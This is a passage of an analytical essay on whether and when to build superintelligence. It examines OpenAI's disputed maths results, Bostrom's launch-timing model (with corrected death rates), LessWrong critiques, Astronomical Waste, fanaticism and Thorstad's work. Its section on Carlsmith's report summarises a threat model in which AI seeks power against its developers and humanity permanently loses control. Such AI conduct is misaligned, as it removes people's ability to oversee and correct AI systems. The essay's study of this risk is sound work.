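Lean can't check whether the code states what people wanted to prove, or whether it matches the accompanying paper. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found a mismatch between code and paper in OpenAI's September solution to another Millennium problem, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, but a different one from the paper's. The article also says that OpenAI is withholding a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, a framework in physics, while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. OpenAI says nearly every paper in its October results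 came from one prompt to one agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes MIT's Andrew Sutherland, who told Scientific American that such claims are unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results.

In biology, Amodei's strongest example in 2024 was AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won its creators a Nobel Prize. He counts it as a proof of principle but admits that it is a narrow tool in a narrow domain. It therefore only weakly supports his picture of AI as a biologist that plans and runs whole projects.

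A large gain in speed at one stage of a project can produce a much smaller gain overall. Suppose, for illustration, that writing code is half the work of releasing a program, that AI makes that half three times as fast, and that everything else takes as long as before. People could then release 50% more programs in the same time. Even if coding took no time, they could release only twice as many.

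The same limit also applies to medicine. If a tenth of the time it takes to develop a cure is waiting that nobody can shorten, greater intelligence can make the project at most ten times as fast. Running many projects at once would produce more cures per year, but each patient would still have to wait for the slowest stage in developing the cure they needed.

These results don't measure what an ASI would do, because they come from weaker systems working alongside people, who often choose the problems and do much of the follow-up work. An ASI that could run laboratories and factories by itself might remove many of the bottlenecks, in which case results from present systems greatly understate the benefits. The mathematical results could instead lead us to overestimate them. Understanding AI suggests that the ability to prove the Riemann Hypothesis may not carry over far beyond maths and coding,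 so the same models might struggle to plan a wedding. Yudkowsky expects the methods to work on anything "you can definitely test". A treatment for ageing may not fit either description for a long time, because testing whether it extends life takes decades, while a computer can check a proof in hours or days. Better theorem-proving is also no evidence about who would get the treatment, or whether the people in charge would want them to have it.

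### Whether benefits and catastrophes need the same evidence

If the benefits are this speculative, defenders of ASI can fairly point out that the catastrophes are speculative too. *Beyond Catastrophe*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this complaint about the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2022 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* Carlsmith describes a scenario in which developers have strong incentives to deploy AI that can plan and that understands how power works, it is very hard to ensure that this AI never seeks power against their wishes, people fail to correct it in time, and humanity permanently loses control of its future. *Beyond Catastrophe* argues that there should be an equally careful account of "uber-beneficence", or outcomes of profound and lasting value.

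The complaint is right that benefits and harms should be held to the same standard. Carlsmith's path also has several steps, and four steps at 80% each give a combined probability of 41% for a harm just as they do for a benefit, with the same warnings about correlation and substitutes. The two sides also need similar assumptions about what AI will be able to do. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei discusses the risks of powerful AI and defines it in the same words he used when discussing its benefits. Anyone who expects AI to be capable of redesigning the human body should therefore take seriously that it might be able to overpower us.

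Judging predictions of cures and catastrophe by the same standards doesn't make the two outcomes equally likely. Once an AI is capable enough, a cure still needs trials, factories, fair access and goodwill, while a catastrophe may need only one failure of control. But companies can make money from cures and almost nobody wants extinction, so people will work hard to develop cures and to prevent a catastrophe. Each side therefore has to argue for the steps that lead to the outcome it predicts.

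Critics of ASI don't always meet their own standard of evidence. The draft chapter calls for extraordinary evidence of the benefits, but offers no comparable evidence for its suggestion that the attempt to build ASI could itself drive humanity extinct by worsening climate change.

A software veteran writing in Persuasion makes the opposite mistake. He says the usual argument about AI becomes much more plausible if we replace "destroy humanity" with "save humanity". He grants that AI could help someone design a deadly virus, but says the same AI could help others develop a vaccine, and might also protect us from asteroids or the collapse of food supplies. The virus example shows that AI could be useful for both attack and defence, but not which would win. A virus needs to get out only once, while a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and distributed before it saves anybody.

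ASI also can't protect us from more danger than we already face. If asteroids, plagues and everything else besides AI have a 2% chance of killing us all this century, ASI can lower our risk by at most two percentage points. Launching an ASI with a 10% chance of causing extinction would therefore leave us in more danger than before. He is arguing against a ban on superintelligence, but ordinary AI may be able to design the vaccine.

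Majid Rafizadeh, a political scientist, argues in Arab News that we imagine a domineering ASI because we project human rivalries onto machines. He may be right, but he supports the hope of a kind ASI partly by observing that the most intelligent people tend to be kind, which also projects a human trait onto machines. He admits that nobody has observed intelligence at the level of ASI and that catastrophe remains possible.

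People who object to holding harms and benefits to the same standard of evidence usually argue that an irreversible loss differs in kind from a missed benefit. If people delay launching ASI, they can still launch it later, but they can't undo a launch that kills everyone. This is a reason to weigh the loss more heavily or to wait for information, but not to accept weaker evidence that the loss will happen.

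How much irreversibility matters depends on how valuable the world would be without ASI. Suppose the end state is worth 100, extinction 0, and a lasting world without ASI *w*. Suppose also that the available design has a 20% chance of being fatal, and that a year of testing would reveal for certain whether it is. Launching now is worth 80. If the year's delay reduces the value by 3 and people abandon a fatal design for good, waiting is worth 80 + 0.2*w* − 3, so it is better whenever *w* is more than 15. Waiting is therefore clearly better for someone who thinks a lasting world without ASI is worth half as much as the end state, but not for someone who thinks it is worth a tenth as much.

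Real tests would be less reliable than that, which weakens the case for waiting. But engineers might fix a fatal design instead of abandoning it, which would make waiting more worthwhile. Delay also has irreversible losses. wolajacy fears that a pause would become permanent, and some people would die during the year of testing, before the launch. The 3 units have to account for these deaths, and may be far too few.

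## The argument from the lives of people alive today

Bostrom's 2026 paper focuses on the people who would die during a delay. He counts only how long and how well people alive today would live, and leaves out future generations and "arcane" matters such as aliens and the possibility that we live in a simulation.

Bostrom compares building ASI to surgery on a patient with severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette, as some writers have. Without the operation, the patient has a small chance of dying each day, and the risk accumulates. The operation could kill the patient at once, but if it works it gives many more years in better health. Whether and when to operate depends on how the patient feels about risk and whether a better surgeon will soon be available. Bostrom argues that humanity is in a similar position, because about 170,000 people die every day and the rest of us will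 die within decades. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence, and he answers that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it.

He is right that doing nothing is also dangerous, but his comparison with heart surgery is misleading. His patient has only months to live without the operation, while the average person has about 40 years left, so most of us can wait much longer for a safer launch. A failed launch would also kill everyone, including people who would have refused the risk, whereas a heart operation endangers only the patient, who can refuse it.

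### Now or never

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching ASI immediately and never launching it. He puts average remaining life without ASI at 40 years, which is roughly the gap between a global life expectancy of 73 and a median age of just over 30. He then supposes that a successful ASI would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. People who faced that rate for ever would live about 1,400 years on average. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy when

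(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. Even a 3% chance of 1,400 years comes to 42 years, slightly more than the 40 people have now.

The threshold is lower if the benefits of ASI are smaller. If ASI adds only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk is 33%, or 67% if life after ASI is also twice as good.

This does not mean that anyone should launch at a 97% risk, because launching later might be better still. Bostrom therefore considers when to launch.

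### When to launch

The timing model needs four quantities:

- *m*₀ is the mortality hazard before ASI. Bostrom sets it at 1/40, or 2.5% a year, to match a remaining life of 40 years.
- *m*₁ is the mortality hazard after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or about 0.07% a year.
- *p*₀ is the probability that a launch today would kill everyone.
- *r* is the rate of safety progress. If research removes a fraction *g* of the remaining risk each year, *r* = −ln(1 − *g*), so removing 10% a year gives an *r* of about 0.105.

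After *t* years the risk has fallen to *p* = *p*₀e^(−*rt*). Waiting a little longer lowers it at a yearly rate of *rp*. But people die while they wait, and a fraction 1 − *p* of them would have survived a launch, so the loss is *m*₀(1 − *p*) a year. We subtract *m*₁ from this because everyone else gets to live through the wait, and a year is about 1/1,400 of the life they hope for. The best time to launch is when the gain from waiting has shrunk to the size of the loss:

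*rp* = *m*₀(1 − *p*) − *m*₁.

Solving for the time gives Bostrom's formula for the best launch date,

*t*\* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch immediately. Here are some of the results from Bostrom:

| Risk removed each year | Risk today 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
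| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(His own table has 14.3 years in the top right corner too, which looks like a slip, because his formula gives 31.4.)

When the risk is high, the best wait is longest if research reduces the risk slowly but steadily. If research removes 90% of the risk each year, a short wait is enough. If it removes none, waiting doesn't help, so it is best to launch immediately even at a 95% risk. At 99%, which is above the 97% threshold, it is best never to launch.

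The best date also implies a level of risk at which to stop waiting. If research removes 10% of the risk each year, that level is about 18.6%, whatever the risk was at the start. This is slightly riskier than Russian roulette with one bullet in a six-chamber revolver. Bostrom rejects the comparison because the people taking the risk are already dying.

### Impatience, caution and the worst off

Bostrom then adds a discount rate, which reflects only impatience because the model already includes the chance of dying first. At 3% a year, a 1,400-year life is worth about 33 years today and a 40-year life about 18. This makes the long life less than twice as good as the ordinary one, instead of 35 times as good, so the acceptable risk in the now-or-never choice drops from 97% to 44%. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, the best wait rises from zero to 29 years.

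ASI might also make life better, which favours launching earlier. At the same discount rate, a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year justifies waiting 2.6 years if life after ASI is only longer, but no wait at all if it is also twice as good. Beyond a certain point, further improvement hardly changes the best launch date. Even if life after ASI were infinitely good, waiting would be better at any risk above about 34%, because it would make us more likely to reach that life. The value of that life cancels out when launching now is compared with waiting, so people who agree about it can still disagree about delay.

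If life after ASI would be much better, impatience favours building it sooner, because impatient people mind another year of ordinary life more. In Bostrom's results for a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the best wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years if ASI only makes life longer, but shortens it from 7.7 to 5.7 years if ASI also makes life twice as good.

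People may also value the first extra decades more than the later ones. Few would accept a coin toss that would either kill them or double their remaining years. Bostrom therefore tries a utility function in which the value of a life is proportional to its length raised to the power 0.74, a typical estimate from health economics. A 1,400-year life is then about 14 times as good as a 40-year one, and the now-or-never threshold is still 93%. With discounting and a doubled quality of life, a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year then justifies waiting 1.1 years.

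This utility function may not be cautious enough. Someone who had it would refuse the coin toss but accept a 65% chance of doubling their remaining years against a 35% chance of dying today. I doubt many people would accept that gamble. The economist Charles Jones, who models the trade-off between growth and extinction risk, also finds that the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra benefits lose value.

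The best launch date also differs from person to person. If research removes 10% of the risk each year, then by Bostrom's formula a patient with a mortality hazard of 10% a year should want to launch at any risk below about 48%. A healthy young person with a hazard of 0.1% a year should want to wait until the risk is below 0.3%.

Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off favours launching superintelligence sooner. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one, and many of them can't wait for a safer one. But it isn't obvious that the old are worse off than the young. On what he calls the "full cup" view, dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but living much longer adds little. The young then have the stronger claim to priority, and a hasty launch could stop them from reaching that age.

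He rejects this view because people mostly dislike the illness and loneliness that come with old age, which ASI might remove. He also cites a 1998 study by Tsevat and colleagues of hospital patients aged 80 or over. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. That is good evidence that old people value staying alive, but it doesn't show whether living through one's 600s would be worth as much as living through one's sixties.

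### Pausing once the system exists

Bostrom also separates the years before anyone can launch an ASI from any deliberate pause after that. He expects the pause to be more useful, because researchers could examine the actual system and use it to help with their work. In his example, safety work removes nearly half the risk within 16 months, at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months and 25% a year for the following year. The rate then falls to 5% or 10% a year for five years, and to 2% after that.

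These assumptions favor short pauses. Bostrom finds that the best pause would be 1.3 years if a system with a 20% risk existed today, and 3.6 months if the risk were 5%. These two lengths recur in his results because he assumes that progress slows down at those points. If research kept up its early pace for three years, many of the best pauses would be longer.

He also considers building AGI quickly and then pausing before launch, advice he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose AGI is five years away by default and the risk is 20%. If someone could build it immediately, the best plan would be to do so, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years ahead of schedule.

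This plan only works if hurrying doesn't make the system more dangerous or the pause less likely. Bostrom counts the safety research lost by shortening the period before the pause, but not the shortcuts developers might take in a rush. A developer that had raced to be first might also find it hard to stop. Bostrom estimates the leader's advantage at a few months. A pause of 1.3 years would outlast it, so competitors would have to stop too.

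Testing the system could work better than pausing for a fixed time. In another version of the model, developers don't know how risky the system is, and they test it each time safety work has removed another fifth of the risk. A system with a 20% risk fails a test 20% of the time. The developers launch sooner if the system passes and later if it fails. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.3 to 3.2 years and reduces the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another, testing shortens the wait by two years and slightly raises the risk, but people still do better overall. These gains depend on developers holding back a system that fails.

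### If the long life is only a possibility

All of this assumes that everyone who survives the launch gets the long life. Suppose instead that they get it with probability *s*, and otherwise keep the 40 years they would have had anyway. A successful launch is then worth 40 + 1,360*s* years on average, and the acceptable risk in the now-or-never choice is

1 − 40/(40 + 1,360*s*).

Bostrom doesn't make this calculation, but it is easy to add to his model, with or without discounting:

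| Chance that survivors get the long life | Acceptable risk, no discounting | Acceptable risk, 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97% | 44% |
| 50% | 94% | 28% |
| 10% | 77% | 7% |
| 1% | 25% | 0.8% |

Without discounting, doubt about the benefit weakens the argument slowly. Even if *s* is only 41%, the figure for the four-step cure for ageing, the acceptable risk is still 93%. Showing that the long life is unlikely isn't enough to refute Bostrom, because its chance would have to fall to about one in 300 before a 10% risk of extinction became too high.

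The argument holds despite so much doubt because 1,400 years is so long. With a 3% discount rate, a 50% chance of living that long justifies only a 28% risk. If ASI would add only 20 years, a 50% chance of gaining them justifies a 20% risk, even without discounting.

Doubt about the long life also lengthens the best wait. With Bostrom's hazards and a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 8 months if the long life is certain, about a year if *s* is 41%, and just under 3 years if *s* is 10%.

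### How many people die while they wait

The mortality hazard affects the timing much more. Bostrom cites 170,000 deaths a day, which amounts to 0.76% of a world population of 8.2 billion each year. But his model uses a hazard of 2.5% a year, which would mean about 560,000 deaths a day, more than three times the real number.

The gap arises because he assumes that everyone has the same chance of dying at every age, and that chance must be 2.5% a year to give an average remaining life of 40 years. Real people are much more likely to die at 80 than at 20, so they can have 40 years left on average even though fewer than 1% of them die this year. A short delay harms only the people who die during it, so the present death rate is the right one for judging it.

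Putting 0.76% into Bostrom's formula makes the best wait much longer. For a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the wait goes from about 8 months to about 11 years, and the risk at launch falls from 18.6% to about 6%. With a 10% risk, the best choice changes from launching immediately to waiting nearly 5 years. With a 50% risk, the best wait goes from 9 years to 20. These figures come from changing only *m*₀ and are not Bostrom's own.

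Eleven years is probably too long, though, because the model includes only people alive today, and their death rate will rise as they age. If it has risen to 1% by the time of the decision, the best wait is about 8.6 years, and if it has risen to 1.5%, about 5 years.

The result also depends on caring only about length of life. With a 3% discount rate and life twice as good after ASI, correcting the hazard lengthens the best wait from zero to only about 2.4 years. The correction still favours waiting, but the best wait depends on how much better we expect life after ASI to be and how impatient we are to reach it.

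### Amodei's extra year or two

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) calls for a slowdown that would provide "an extra year or two". Whether people alive today should want the extra time depends on how much safer it would make the launch of superintelligence.

About 0.76% of people alive today would die during a one-year delay, so the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least roughly 0.76 percentage points. A two-year delay would have to lower it by roughly 1.5 points. Bostrom's condition for the best launch date gives somewhat lower figures. With the corrected hazard and a 20% risk, the break-even reduction for a one-year delay is about 0.54 points. A speed limit that delayed a launch by only 60 to 90 days would have to lower the risk by 0.1 to 0.2 points.

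A year of work has to reduce the risk by 0.76 percentage points to break even, which is harder when the present risk is lower. At 50%, Irving's estimate, the work has to remove about 1/66 of the risk. At 10% it has to remove about 1/13, which still seems achievable. At 1% it has to remove three-quarters, so someone who thinks ASI is already that safe has little reason to wait. With Bostrom's hazard of 2.5%, the break-even would be roughly 2.5 points, and Amodei's proposal would be much harder to defend.

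Supporters of a slowdown face two further problems. The slowdown has to delay everyone's launch, because the risk could rise if careful developers stopped and careless ones carried on. And if Bostrom is right that safety work goes fastest once the system exists, a year's delay improves safety less now than it would at that point. Supporters could reply that nobody can be sure a later delay will happen.

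### Why path harms favour speed in this model

In Bostrom's model, path harms are a reason to hurry rather than slow down. Anything that kills people before the launch raises *m*₀, and anything that makes their lives worse lowers the quality of the years they spend waiting. Both effects count against waiting, because a successful launch would end them.

Bostrom expects the period just before AGI to be dangerous. Weaker systems could help people make biological weapons, deploy large numbers of autonomous drones, disrupt politics or set off a major war. They might also produce new medicines, but these would have to go through trials before they saved many lives, so he thinks death rates are more likely to rise than fall. If a system with a 20% risk existed today, doubling the mortality hazard once AGI is available would shorten the best pause from 1.3 years to less than 7 months.

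Whether this reasoning is right depends on what causes the harm. If criminals already have the dangerous tools, the harm will continue for as long as we wait, and a better AI might stop it. But many path harms, such as the Hugging Face break-in and sudden layoffs, come from the race itself. Slowing down could reduce them, but the model leaves this out because its hazard before launch doesn't depend on the speed of development.

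Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fast route to ASI takes two years and path harms kill an extra 0.5% of people a year, while a slow route takes four years and path harms kill an extra 0.1% a year. Path harms then kill 1% of people on the fast route and 0.4% on the slow one. Ordinary deaths during the slow route's two extra years add another 1.5%, so more people still die before launch on the slow route, but the difference is about 0.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 if path harms are ignored. A smaller gain in safety would therefore be enough to justify the slow route.

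A permanent loss of labour income favours caution in a different way, because it would make life after the launch worse and so give people less reason to hurry.

A medical breakthrough that didn't need ASI would also make waiting less risky. Bostrom gives the example of learning that the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years. Most of us could then wait 50 years for a very safe launch with about the same risk of dying as we face today in waiting less than 10 years.

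### From a launch date to a policy

Bostrom warns that his analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself. It treats the launch date as something one person can set, but nobody controls it, and attempts to change it could backfire. A pause might push the work into secret military programmes or less careful countries. It might also let better chips pile up, so that progress is more explosive when the pause ends. If a pause came too early and nothing seemed to happen, people might refuse to pause later, when it would matter more.

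He is least worried about a leading developer that uses up its lead on extra precautions, because that pause ends when competitors catch up. A government ban could last too long, and an international one could become permanent because the work could not continue anywhere. Each time the launch date arrived, people might decide to wait a little longer. This could happen even if everyone was rational. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group may have good reasons to wait.

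These worries are reasonable, but they are stated without probabilities, as the promised benefits often are. Calls for a pause might also do good by bringing more money into safety work, as Bostrom acknowledges.

### The discussion on LessWrong

Bostrom also posted the paper on the online forum LessWrong, where Jan Kulveit objected that people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. They want their children to be happy, they don't want the world to end, and they may want to live in a world they can understand. A patient's own wishes matter in surgery, but Kulveit thought Bostrom had left the decision to a planner who maximises welfare. He also expected people to quote the paper as support for going faster, despite its warnings.

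Bostrom replied that he wasn't claiming this moral view was correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He was examining one part of a more complicated ethics in isolation. He said that people's concern for their children favours waiting, but their concern for their parents favours speed. On understanding the world, he said that most people already don't understand most technology, and that AI could help by explaining it. He also denied taking the decision away from the patient, because working out the risks of an operation doesn't settle who should choose whether to have it. He conceded that people might well misuse the paper.

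His reply about families is only partly convincing. Concern for parents and concern for children may roughly cancel out in a choice between dates, but almost nobody who has parents or children wants everyone to die. If each person counted extinction as a loss equal to 1,400 years of life, in addition to their own death, the now-or-never threshold would fall from 97% to about 49%, even with no weight given to the interests of future people. If the additional loss were equal to 40 years, the threshold would fall only to 94%.

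Haggstrom makes a similar criticism in *Full speed ahead!*. He doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a thousand-year life, and he wants most of humanity to consent before anyone launches a superintelligence. If he is right about their preferences, either people value long lives much less than the model assumes, or they dislike this kind of gamble much more.

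A commenter whom another participant calls Oliver attacked the moral view itself. He compared ignoring future people to ignoring everyone you would have to kill to stay alive. He also complained that Bostrom states conclusions without repeating the assumption behind them, as when Bostrom calls surgery "the appropriate analogy". Bostrom answered that the paper's title already limits it to existing people. He added that governments decide on an even narrower basis, since they care little about foreigners and leave large debts to their successors.

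Oliver accepted that governments give future people less weight, but pointed out that this is very different from not minding extinction as long as everyone alive dies happy. He suggested asking a politician how bad it would be if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily. Another commenter doubted that most people care so much about extinction, citing falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people didn't rate extinction as uniquely bad when asked in the most direct way. Birth rates are weak evidence, because people can have few children and still want others to have them. The survey is better evidence, but people can think extinction is very bad without thinking it uniquely bad.

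Oliver also thought that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on a tiny hope of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. The gambles the model allows are not quite that extreme. If an earlier generation had one chance in 10,000 of gaining the long life, and people otherwise kept their 40 years, the acceptable risk of extinction would have been about 0.3%, which is still more than 30 times the chance of success. With a 1% chance of success, the acceptable risk is 25%. If four generations in a row had taken that gamble, humanity would have had only about a 32% chance of surviving.

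## The argument from the size of the future

Oliver objected that Bostrom's 2026 paper leaves out everyone who might be born later. In Bostrom's early work, those people carry nearly all the weight. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, begins with the stars, whose energy is mostly heating empty space. An advanced civilisation could use it to support people, so each year without such a civilisation is a year in which an enormous number of good lives go unlived. His argument has five steps:

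1. There is room for a huge number of lives. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that ours belongs to, has about 10¹³ stars. If each supported 10 billion people, 10²³ people could be alive at once. If computers around each star ran simulated human minds instead, there could be about 10³⁸.
2. Those lives would be worth living. Most people think present lives usually are, and a civilisation that could settle a supercluster could probably provide decent conditions.
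3. Value adds up. A happy life counts for just as much when billions of others exist, and for just as much in a million years as today.
4. Delay is therefore very expensive. Each second of it loses more than ten trillion possible lives, or about 10²⁹ if we count simulated minds.
5. Extinction is far more expensive still. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay we could realistically cause would last years or decades.

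The last step leads Bostrom to conclude that lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. He advises utilitarians, who want to maximise total wellbeing, simply to minimise existential risk. Without that step, the argument would favour developing technology as fast as possible.

### One year against a billion

Suppose the valuable future would last a billion years, with every year equally good. Starting a year later would lose a billionth of the total, so the wait is worthwhile if it raises our chance of getting that future by as little as a billionth. People alive today needed an extra 0.76 percentage points of safety to justify the same delay, which is almost eight million times as much. The argument also holds for much shorter futures. If the future lasted 10,000 years, a year's delay would have to add only a hundredth of a percentage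 point.

Discounting makes much more difference. At 3% a year, a billion good years are worth about as much as 33 undiscounted ones, so a year's delay loses about 3% of the total, and a billionth of extra safety is far too little to justify it. Bostrom says his conclusion can hold with some discounting, but this is true only at very low rates. He also notes that utilitarians usually reject the idea that other people's welfare matters less because it comes later.

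On this view the end state outweighs everything else, but the argument favours caution because we might not reach it. If we were certain to reach it under every policy, a year's delay would mean about 10³⁶ fewer simulated lives and bring no benefit, so we should hurry. Whether the size of the future is a reason for speed or for safety therefore depends on whether we assume that we will get it.

Caution doesn't always mean delay, however, since a pause that became permanent would also forfeit the end state. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, even if people live on comfortably. So wolajacy, who fears that a pause would never end, and Yudkowsky, who fears a rushed launch, could both accept the argument. It shows how much the probabilities matter, but both writers would still have to estimate those probabilities.

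### What happens to path harms

A billion people living on Earth for a billion years would amount to 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Bostrom treats this as a conservative estimate because it leaves out space travel and simulated minds. A path harm that killed 10 million people would be a loss of one-billionth of that total. It would matter very little, about as much as a year's delay or a one-billionth change in the risk of extinction, and layoffs and hacked websites would matter even less.

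Bostrom's early papers describe past disasters in a similar way. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he lists the world wars, the Black Death and AIDS, and says that from the perspective of humankind as a whole, even the worst of them are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". In *The Future of Humanity*, he calls a collapse of civilisation from which people could recover "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind".

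Both passages include qualifications that critics sometimes leave out. The 2002 paper calls such events tragic for the people affected, and says that a disaster isn't acceptable or minor just because humanity can endure it. In the later essay, Bostrom adds that perhaps we should simply regard both a collapse and an extinction as unimaginably bad.

*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that world wars and the enslavement of much of the world don't count as existential under Bostrom's scheme. This is accurate, and the qualifications don't fully answer it, since someone can sincerely call a massacre horrible and still use a calculation in which it makes no practical difference. Bostrom also points out that the world wars and the Spanish flu barely show on a graph of world population. But births offset deaths on such a graph, and later births do nothing for the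 people who died.

Path harms can still matter through their effects on the long run. Bostrom thinks that saving a billion lives would almost certainly change total existential risk, for better or worse, by enough to outweigh the direct benefit. Some early harms might also make a bad feature of the world permanent, in which case they would matter a great deal. But this way of counting has the odd implication that the Hugging Face break-in would have been a very good thing even if it had killed thousands of people, as long as it frightened companies into better security and so reduced extinction risk by a millionth. Many critics think we owe something to the people harmed, whatever the overall balance of good and harm.

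### Tiny chances of vast value

Bostrom takes the reasoning much further than a delay of a year. He supposes that there is just a 1% chance that the future could hold 10⁵² lives, mostly simulated. He concludes that lowering existential risk by as little as 10⁻²⁰ would do 100 billion times as much good as saving a billion people. (His figures actually give about 10²¹ times as much, so he has understated his own case by a factor of ten billion.)

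Philosophers call this kind of reasoning fanatical. A fanatical decision rule prefers a tiny chance of a good outcome to any certain good, provided the uncertain one is large enough. Haggstrom wrote in a 2016 book that he felt "extremely uneasy" about politicians taking one of Bostrom's claims of this kind literally. He now thinks the warning applies even more strongly to Bostrom's paper on timing, though that paper mostly recommends launching soon.

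We could avoid fanaticism by ignoring very small probabilities, but then we would have to decide what counts as one action. If we ignored probabilities below one in a million, a thousand safety checks that each cut extinction risk by one in two million would each count as worthless, even though together they would cut it by one in 2,000.

There is also a direct argument for fanaticism. It seems sensible to swap a certain good for a 99% chance of one ten times as large, and just as sensible to repeat the swap, giving up another hundredth of the remaining chance each time. After 2,000 swaps, the chance of getting anything is about two in a billion. Anyone who finds that result unacceptable has to refuse one of the swaps, and it is hard to say which. One could hold that extra lives add less and less value once there are enough of them, so that at some point no good is ten times as valuable as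 the last. That means giving up the third step of Bostrom's argument.

Fanaticism is a serious problem for someone choosing between a malaria charity and a project with a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving the world, but much less of a problem for the delay law. If the risk from AI is anywhere near Irving's or Hubinger's estimate, a year of safety work might change it by a percentage point or more, and it isn't fanatical to care about a 1% chance of saving everyone. But those who rely on ordinary probabilities like these can't also claim that a one-billionth cut in risk would be enough.

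### Effects that nobody can foresee

Another objection is that we are clueless about the long-run effects of our actions. A delay to ASI would change which companies survive, who wins elections and which children are born, and any of these might matter more in a thousand years than the safety research done during the delay. If the distant future outweighs everything else and we can't predict our effects on it, we can't use the argument to decide what to do.

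One reply is that unforeseeable effects cancel out. A delay could cause the birth of a future dictator, but it could equally well prevent one, so we can ignore both possibilities. This works when we have no reason to expect one more than the other, but not when we have reasons on both sides and no way to compare them. For example, a slowdown gives researchers time, but it may also help an authoritarian state catch up. Suppose the extra research raises the chance of a safe outcome by one percentage point, and the political effects change it by anything from minus three points to plus three. Someone who treats that range as symmetrical will expect a net gain of one point and support the slowdown. But if we have no basis for placing the middle of the range at zero rather than at minus two, we can't say whether the slowdown helps.

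A better reply is that the effects of extinction are unusually easy to predict. The effects of most changes fade or get mixed up with those of other changes, but if everyone dies this century, no one will be alive in the year 3000. An action that clearly makes extinction less likely therefore has a predictable effect on the distant future, though saying that the future would be good requires a further assumption.

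This reply helps only with actions whose effect on the risk is large enough for us to tell its direction. Nobody can say whether a given law raises or lowers the risk of extinction by a billionth, so in practice people who rely on the billion-year ratio still need the same evidence as everyone else about whether slower development is safer.

### A smaller future

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, accepts for the sake of argument that value adds up and that we should maximise its expected amount. He argues that the expected future is much smaller than longtermists claim. (Longtermists hold that improving the distant future is among our most important moral tasks.) In *High risk, low reward* (Thorstad, 2023), he starts with a simple model in which every century has the same value *v* and the same probability *r* of ending in extinction. The expected value of the future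 is then

*v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

This is only four times the value of one century if the risk is 20% a century, and nearly a thousand times if the risk is 0.1%.

If we cut this century's risk by a fraction *f* without affecting later centuries, our chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. Surviving gives us this century's value and everything expected after it, worth *v*/*r* in total. The expected gain is therefore *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*, which doesn't depend on *r*. Halving the risk is worth half a century's value whether the risk starts at 20% or 2%, and eliminating it for the century is worth only *v*. A higher risk this century gives us more to remove, but if later centuries are just as dangerous, we can also expect less value from the future.

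If later centuries are better than this one, the gain is larger. But Thorstad finds that high risk then reduces it even more sharply. The figures below give the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, as a multiple of the present century's value:

| How value grows | Risk of 20% a century | Risk of 0.2% a century |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| In proportion to time | 0.5 | 50 |
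| With the square of time | 4.5 | 49,950 |

Thorstad makes a related point in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023). Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives require humanity to survive for ten million centuries. For a one in 100 million chance of surviving that long, existential risk would have to stay below about two in a million per century, roughly a hundred thousand times lower than the 15% to 20% that many longtermists expect this century. Reducing one danger also achieves less if others remain. Thorstad reworks a 2017 estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of the cost of preventing biological catastrophes. On one of their models, saving a year of life cost between $31 and $1,600. Once he includes a 20% risk per century from all causes, it costs between $12,500 and $625,000.

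The usual reply is that we are in a "time of perils", in which risk is high now but will become very low if we survive. Suppose this century's risk is 20% and every later century's is 0.01%. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, to 18%, is then worth 200 centuries like ours. If the risk stayed at 20% in every later century, the same cut would be worth only a tenth of a century. Thorstad thinks the evidence for a time of perils is poor.

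For ASI, the time of perils is a claim about the end state. The hope is that a safe superintelligence would protect people from later plagues, wars and rival machines for millions of years. The argument from the size of the future doesn't assume that we will reach this end state, but it does assume that the end state would last. That assumption needs evidence too, and a successful launch wouldn't show that the protection would last.

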